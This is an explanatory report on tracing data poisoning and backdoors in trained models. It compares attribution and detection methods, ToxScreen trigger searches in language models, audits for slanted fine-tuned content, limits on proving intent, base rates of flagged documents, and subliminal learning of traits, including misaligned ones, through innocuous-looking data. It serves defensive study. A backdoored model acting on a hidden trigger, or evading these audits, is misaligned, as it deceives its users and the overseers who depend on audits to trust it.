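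For Qwen2.5-7B, the table gives the share of the top 100 examples that were poisoned. In the second test, 5% of the training data consisted of answers to harmful requests. In the third, 10% contained false statements, including some that confused silver with sodium.

| Method | Backdoor | Harmful answers | False facts about silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Influence functions | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
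| TracIn | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| LoGra | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| LESS | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On the backdoor test, the gradient-based methods were close to chance for all three models. Li and colleagues point out that the poisoned and clean examples were very similar, and that the size of a gradient depends heavily on the length of the answer. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because LESS compares only the directions of gradients, which helped it find harmful answers but hardly helped with the backdoor. Some gradient-based methods were useful for producing short lists of poisoned examples. In the test about silver, 98% of the ten examples that influence functions ranked highest were poisoned.

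RepT's near-perfect scores came from favourable conditions. The investigator had a prompt containing the trigger, and every poisoned example contained the same trigger. A simple keyword search for unusual words shared by the prompt and the training data might have worked as well, but the comparison did not include one. The clean examples were a random selection from a public set of instructions, with no hard examples or harmless look-alikes. In Jiao and colleagues' filtering test, safe look-alikes made a method based on internal states much less accurate, so RepT might also do worse on a more realistic mixture.

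### Searching without a known bad output

An investigator who only suspects manipulation has no bad output to start from. Hammoudeh and Lowd extended their method to this case. They reasoned that if an attacker can add only a few examples, each one must strongly affect the model's prediction for the target. Most predictions depend weakly on many training examples, so a prediction that depends strongly on unusually many of them may be the target of an attack.

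Their procedure, FIT, works in three steps:

- Calculate the renormalised influence of every training example on each test item that the investigator is concerned about.
- Flag test items with an unusual number of highly influential training examples.
- Remove the exceptionally influential training examples for the flagged items, and leave the rest of the data alone.

The investigator needs the training data, saved checkpoints and a list of test items to examine, but doesn't need to have seen a bad output, know the trigger or have data known to be clean. Hammoudeh and Lowd report success with images, text and speech, including against an attacker who tried to evade the method. Using their best influence score, they often found all the malicious examples without flagging any clean ones. However, the method assumes that the attack succeeded and that its target is on the list.

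FIT offers some protection for rare, legitimate examples because it removes only those that strongly affect a flagged item. Neural networks can learn a rare case from one or two examples, and deleting every influential example would destroy that ability. But FIT could mistakenly flag a rare test item that itself depends on a few influential examples.

Carlini instead looked at how training examples influence one another. He used *semi-supervised learning*, in which a model learns from a few labelled images and guesses the labels of many unlabelled ones as it trains. He poisoned some of the unlabelled images to cause an error on a chosen test image. The poisoned images had to affect the model's guesses for each other to cause this error, whereas many other images each slightly influence the guess for an ordinary image.

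Carlini measured this by recording the model's predictions for every unlabelled image after each epoch and comparing how they changed. If the probability of "dog" rises by 0.1 and then 0.3 for one image, and by the same amounts one epoch later for another, he treats the first image as having influenced the second. He calculates the squared distance between the two series of changes, and a small value indicates strong influence. Carlini acknowledges that a match can be a coincidence, but the method takes 10 to 100 times less computation than influence functions.

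The method then averages the distance from each image to its five closest neighbours. In one run on CIFAR-10, with 0.2% of the data poisoned, clean images had an average distance of about 0.02, while every poisoned image was below 0.0002. The method separated poisoned from clean images perfectly in every task where the attack worked. Where the attack failed, the method still found all the poisoned images but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones.

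This is the most impressive of the image results because the investigator needed no bad output, trigger or clean reference data. The clean images were also the ordinary contents of CIFAR-10, which include some hard images, although Carlini did not report results for the hard ones separately. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates, whose predictions naturally change together during training. However, the method exploits how this particular attack works, and Carlini expects future attacks to defeat it. It also relies on repeated passes through the data, which language models often do not make in pretraining.

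### Auditing a model without its training data

People who use a model that someone else trained usually cannot see its training data, so they cannot attribute the model's behaviour to particular examples. They can still look for the planted behaviour or its trigger. If they find either, someone with access to the data can start the attribution from it.

#### Looking for a trigger

In the *ToxScreen* experiments, the investigator had the model's parameters and knew which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests. The investigator had no training data or clean reference model and did not know whether the model was poisoned. The experiments covered about 800 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

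The most successful method was a simple search. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens, one at a time, into roughly 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the bad behaviour. Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the true trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never found the true trigger. They instead found *jailbreaks*, inputs that get past a model's safety training without any backdoor.

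The researchers used information that a real investigator would lack. They added the true trigger to the list of candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A trigger of several words, or one in an unknown position, would be much harder to find. Some backdoors had no fixed trigger. The researchers designed one to activate on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it.

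Ranking first does not always identify a backdoor either. In one Qwen model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidate triggers made it call harmful requests safe, so the trigger's first-place rank was weak evidence of a backdoor. This model is the closest equivalent here to a hard innocent example, because a model that almost any odd input can mislead looks much like one with a backdoor. In another model, the trigger ranked 345th.

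To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input and the model's parameters jointly affected a behaviour such as refusal. This measure, which uses second derivatives, tends to fall when a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates that lowered it by at least 20% removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the true ones. The paper's methods section sets a stricter threshold of 30%, so the 20% threshold may partly reflect these particular models. Each poisoned configuration had a clean model for comparison, but the researchers trained the clean models on the same ordinary data and included none with unusual but innocent behaviour.

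#### Looking for slanted content

A slanted opinion may have no trigger phrase to find. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied models that insert chosen content, such as the name of a country, whenever they do a particular task, such as writing verse. The investigator did not know the task or the content but could query both the fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. The investigator also had a list of 141 tasks that included the right one. The audit has two stages:

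- For each task, give both models the same text and compare the probabilities that they assign to the next token. Keep the three tasks with the largest average difference.
- Sample answers from both models on those tasks. Report manipulation if some new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the base model's.

The second stage is necessary because fine-tuning on ordinary data also changes a model's predictions. In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned 108 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit identified the right task for 56 of them. It did so for 45 of the 53 models in which the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task, but for only 11 of the 55 models with weaker attacks. This difference is partly because the audit's threshold is the same as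 the researchers' definition of a successful attack.

The audit can also miss a strong attack if the planted content is ordinary. One model mentioned birds in 92% of its verses, but the base model also wrote about birds, so the second stage did not count the word as new.

Sun and colleagues tested clean models more carefully than the other studies. They fine-tuned some of their 30 clean models on the target task with its original answers, to check whether learning the task alone would cause a false alarm. The audit flagged only one of the 30, a model that had picked up the phrase "make sure" from harmless training data. Among another 48 clean models, each fine-tuned on a different task, it flagged one or two, depending on the random seed used to generate answers. Most of these false alarms came from a model that used the word "record" in almost every answer.

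The results depend heavily on the list of tasks. When the researchers removed the target task from it, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. More varied ordinary data also made the target harder to find. For 12 poisoned models, the audit identified the right task in 8 cases when the ordinary data covered 20 tasks, but in at most 2 when it covered 40 or 100. Keeping ten tasks after the first stage instead of three brought this back to 8, but the second stage then took 3.3 times as much computation. In the main experiment, keeping ten tasks also made the audit flag three of eight clean models.

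## Can attribution tell manipulation from ordinary difficulty?

An attribution score depends only on the training data, the training run and the behaviour being explained. If a photograph of a stop sign is labelled "speed limit", a tired annotator may have clicked the wrong button, or an attacker may have chosen the label on purpose. The training data is identical in both cases, so the photograph has the same effect on the model and gets the same score. Attribution can show that the photograph did harm, but establishing intent requires evidence about whoever labelled it.

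Groups of examples can reveal more than single ones, because an attacker usually needs many examples to work together. But a group that no attacker planted can have the same structure.

### Backdoor or natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that planted examples can look exactly like an ordinary pattern in the data. In one demonstration, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on these photographs were more likely to classify any picture with a hat added as a cat. Training a model on pictures from a website where owners post their cats in hats could have the same effect.

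An attacker may not need to change the training data. In unmodified ImageNet, tennis balls are so closely tied to the label "tennis ball" that adding one to another photograph can change a model's prediction. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can detect backdoors without assuming something about the clean data or the attack.

They support this claim with examples. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a version of it in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. Their detector decides whether a training set contains backdoored examples. It is given the whole set and the exact distribution of clean data, but no information about the attack. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for any such detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that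 backdoored examples can overlap at least slightly with clean ones. Without any overlap, detection is possible, because clean data could never contain a backdoored example.

If the number of possible examples is finite, a large enough training set might make detection possible, but the required size grows roughly with the square root of that number. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28-by-28-pixel images with 256 shades of grey, so the training set would need more than 10⁹⁰⁰ images.

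The proof applies to detectors that must work against every possible attack. Pichler and colleagues stress that a detector designed for a particular kind of attack can still succeed. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj, 2021) shows that in some natural learning settings no backdoor attack can succeed.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. A *feature* is anything an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Its *strength* is how much the model's output on images with the feature changes when the training set includes one more such image.

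They estimate strength with datamodels, whose weights describe how much each training example affects the output on a given image:

strength of a group ≈ average, over its members, of (mean weight of the group's examples − mean weight of all other examples)

Suppose each image with a red square raises the output on the others by 0.05, while the average image without one raises it by 0.001. The strength of the red square is then the difference, 0.049.

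The method searches for the strongest group of training examples without knowing what they have in common. Finding it exactly would take too long, so the search starts from a random group and swaps examples in and out as long as each swap increases the total. It repeats this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. Examples that keep appearing in the final groups get the highest scores. Khaddaj and colleagues then delete the highest-scoring 10% of the training set and retrain.

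They tested the method on eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10. For four of the attacks, the table shows accuracy on test images containing the trigger. The last column gives the results of an earlier method, which assumes that poisoned examples do not improve the model's accuracy on clean ones.

| Poisoned share and labels | No defence | Khaddaj and colleagues | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, wrong labels | 19.9% | 85.1% | 86.2% |
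| 5%, wrong labels | 12.9% | 83.1% | 85.8% |
| 5%, correct labels | 41.9% | 84.8% | 86.1% |
| 10%, correct labels | 52.1% | 84.7% | 71.3% |

The new method worked against all eight attacks and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points. The earlier method did slightly better on six attacks but much worse on the last one in the table. Khaddaj and colleagues note that attacks with correct labels can violate its assumption.

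A defence can succeed without identifying the planted examples precisely. When 1.5% of the images were poisoned, the method deleted 10% of all images, so at least 85% of the deleted images were not poisoned.

The strongest-feature assumption failed at first for the attack in the second row. Khaddaj and colleagues had fitted the datamodels to models trained on random halves of the data, each containing about 1,250 of the 2,500 poisoned images. That was already enough for the backdoor to work fully, so adding one more had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Strength separated poisoned from clean images with a score of only 60.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Training on random 30% subsets instead raised the score to 99.3. The researchers could recognise the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A real investigator wouldn't know this and would have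 to try several subset sizes.

The assumption also fails if a natural feature is stronger than the backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to target the planted one instead. That is a reasonable argument for protecting a model, but it does not help show that someone manipulated the data. Their example of a strong natural feature is a rare dog breed, since adding a few photographs of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed. The method would delete 10% of the dataset even if nobody had tampered with it, possibly including photographs of the rare breed.

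### Patterns that make manipulation more likely

Some patterns are probably more common in planted data than in data that is hard for ordinary reasons, but each can have an innocent explanation.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's method searches for a small set of training examples with large effects on a single prediction, which can be a sign of manipulation. A rare subgroup can produce the same pattern, as four children did in Koh and Liang's hospital data.

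An attacker can also target a subgroup. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) raised the error rate on one group of similar CIFAR-10 images to 74% with only 126 poisoned examples, while accuracy on other images stayed about the same. The attack needs no trigger, and the poisoned examples resemble the rest of the data. The kind of labelling bias that Jørgensen and colleagues simulated could produce a very similar dataset.

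Another warning sign is a group of examples that mainly support one another. Carlini found poisoned images this way, and Khaddaj and colleagues' search looks for a similar structure. But product descriptions written from one template, or copies of the same press release, may also support one another.

When suspicious examples share a source or date, the cause may be manipulation or an ordinary fault. If one account uploaded them all on the same night, one person may have prepared them together. A faulty labelling tool also produces a cluster of errors, starting on the day someone installed it. Those errors may be very consistent too, like those from the automatic rules in George and colleagues' experiments.

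A trigger with no natural role, such as a meaningless string of characters that appears only in documents with harmful answers, is harder to explain as an accident. But ordinary equipment and software also leave odd marks in data. For example, a hospital that treats the most serious cases might stamp its X-rays, and a model could learn to treat the stamp as a sign of disease.

Normally trained models also respond to strange triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 models downloaded from the internet and found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the image made the model assign 94% of ImageNet's validation images to the same class. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of the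 test reviews.

Tao and colleagues attribute these weaknesses mainly to the composition of the training data. They did not train the models, so they had to assume nobody had tampered with them. If they are right, finding a trigger that works is weak evidence of an attack.

### What share of flagged documents did someone plant?

Planted documents are usually so rare that most of the documents flagged by even a good detector are not planted. In a hypothetical corpus of one million documents, an attacker has planted 250, and another 20,000 are hard for ordinary reasons. If a detector flags 95% of the planted documents, 10% of the hard ones and 0.1% of the rest, only about 7% of the documents it flags are planted.

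| Kind of document | Number | Flagged | Share of all flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 250 | 238 | 7% |
| Hard | 20,000 | 2,000 | 62% |
| Other | 979,750 | 980 | 30% |

The detector is useful because it narrows the search from one planted document in 4,000 to about one in 14. But someone who treated every flagged document as an attack would be wrong 93% of the time. Catching every planted document would raise the share of flagged documents that are planted only from 7% to 8%, while flagging 1% of the hard documents instead of 10% would raise it to 17%.

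The number of flags is also weak evidence of an attack. If those 250 documents had been ordinary ones, the detector would still flag about 2,980 documents, compared with about 3,220 after the attack. An investigator would need to know the number of hard documents very accurately to notice the difference.

Further evidence can change the odds considerably. Suppose one recently created account contributed 80% of the planted documents on the list and 4% of the innocent ones. Keeping only documents from that account leaves about 190 planted and 119 innocent, so the planted share rises to 61%. A pattern that the detector already relies on would help less, because most of the innocent documents on the list would show it too.

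The invented detection rate may be too high for such rare poisoning. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested two detectors whose developers had reported 95% and 100% accuracy with 5% of the data poisoned. With 0.1% poisoned, their accuracy was 54% and 72%. In the invented corpus, 0.025% of the documents are planted. The detectors classify whole models rather than single documents, so their accuracy is not directly comparable to the invented rate.

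False alarms can vary even when the data stays the same. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that its tool could have a 3% false alarm rate on clean data similar to CIFAR-10, depending only on the training seed. At that rate, it would flag 30,000 of a million clean documents. On a set of chest X-rays, the clustering part of the tool raised no false alarms with any of five seeds. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all studies of backdoor defences test only backdoored models and do not report false alarm rates on clean ones.

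An average false-alarm rate can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Many of the 2,000 hard documents on the list might be in the same dialect, for example, and deleting them would make the model worse for people who speak it. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends testing screening methods separately within harmless subgroups for this reason.

People can check a list of 3,220 documents by hand, which would be impractical for a million. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) found that people were much better than automated methods at spotting poisoned examples with changed labels. A reviewer who finds a wrong label still has to work out how it got there.

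### Subliminal learning

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a "student" model on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. *Nature* published the work in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

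The effect persisted after the researchers rigorously removed references to the trait. It also appeared when the teacher wrote code or mathematical reasoning, and when the trait was broadly misaligned behaviour. It occurred only when the teacher and student came from the same base model or from base models that behaved alike. Nature Asia's summary of the paper notes that most of the traits, such as favourite animals, were simple and that the mechanism remains unclear.

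Subliminal learning clearly shows the limits of inferring intent. A developer who trains a model on text generated by an earlier version could pass on an unwanted trait by accident, and an attacker could use the same text to do so deliberately. Human reviewers would see nothing wrong in the text in either case.

Attribution might find the responsible data where a reader cannot, because it does not depend on what a text appears to mean. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three language models with one to seven billion parameters and three target animals for each. They scored number sequences by their influence on answers naming the target animal, trained new models on different parts of the ranking, and asked each model 200 times for its favourite animal. They averaged the results over ten seeds.

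EK-FAC worked well for a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B. Training on the 30% of sequences it ranked highest reproduced the full effect. Its ranking separated the data less clearly for a preference for elephants in the same model.

To compare all nine combinations, Weckbecker and colleagues trained one model on the highest-ranked tenth of the data and another on the lowest-ranked tenth. They took the difference in how often the two models named the animal and divided it by the change that training on all the data produced. A result of 1 means that the ranking separated the data very well, and 0 means not at all. The results ranged from 0.25 to 1.30 when EK-FAC ranked individual tokens, but three of the nine were indistinguishable from zero when it ranked whole sequences. Comparing only the directions of gradients was even less reliable.

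The researchers found no consistent explanation for why a method worked in one case and failed in another, so an investigator who got a weak result could not tell whether the data was harmless or the method had failed. The researchers also knew which trait to look for, and a real investigator might not.

The most effective approach overall was to find *divergence tokens*, the points in a sequence where teachers with different favourite animals would choose different numbers. This requires access to several such teachers, which an investigator who doesn't know the attacker's aim is unlikely to have.

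Training settings also determine whether a student learns the trait. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. The *rank* controls how many are added. The table shows how often a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal after training on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. Before training, it did so 8.9% of the time.

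| LoRA rank | Tested with the system prompt used in training | Tested without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared. Two teams could therefore train on the same numbers and reach opposite conclusions about whether the data was harmful. A team could also miss the trait by testing the model with a different system prompt.

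Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile by-product of LoRA settings, while the *Nature* paper offers a proof that it arises under broad conditions. Some of the strongest early results came from models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders can't check whether the same explanation applies to those results.

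### An order of inquiry

A team that suspects manipulation can start by testing explanations that don't involve an attacker. The first three steps below narrow down the cause of the fault, and the fourth is to look for evidence of how the data responsible got into the training set.

1. *Repeat the training with new seeds.* If the fault returns every time, the team can rule out an unlucky run. If it appears only occasionally, chance is at least part of the explanation. That does not clear the data, because a small number of planted documents might create a backdoor in some runs and not in others.
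2. *Check the evaluation and the settings.* Scoring the old model with the new test code can show whether the measurement changed. Training on the new data with the old settings can rule out the new settings as the sole cause, if the fault remains. If the fault disappears, the data may still have contributed, as the LoRA results show.
3. *Retrain without the suspicious documents.* To limit seed noise, the team should keep the initial parameters and the order of the remaining data fixed. It should also train a comparison model without an equal number of hard documents that nobody suspects. If only removing the suspicious documents cures the fault, they helped cause it. If the fault remains, those documents are not the sole cause, but planted documents that the detector missed could be sustaining it.
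4. *Examine provenance and access records.* Provenance is the history of each document, including where it came from and who changed it. These records can rule out particular explanations of how the harmful data got into the training set.

If the errors began when the team updated its labelling tool and affected every contributor's work, the tool is the likely cause. If an archived copy of a web page contained the suspicious text years before the project began, nobody wrote it to sabotage this particular model. It would be much stronger evidence of an attack if one account had inserted the same trigger into hundreds of unrelated pages just before the team collected its data. Even then, the account's owner may not be responsible, since someone could have stolen the password.

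If another model wrote the data, the team also needs to know which model it was, how it was trained and what instructions it received. Subliminal learning is the clearest reason. The *Nature* paper suggests that safety evaluations may need to examine where models and training data come from, as well as how the models behave.

Records of the training run matter too, because attribution scores can themselves be manipulated. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) demonstrated this for influence functions in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that researchers rarely consider this possibility.

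The team should save the records at the start, even though it examines them last, because someone may delete suspicious documents or old access logs may expire. Text collected from the open web may have no record of who wrote it or why. The team can still remove documents that retraining has shown to be harmful, but it may be unable to determine whether anyone intended the harm.
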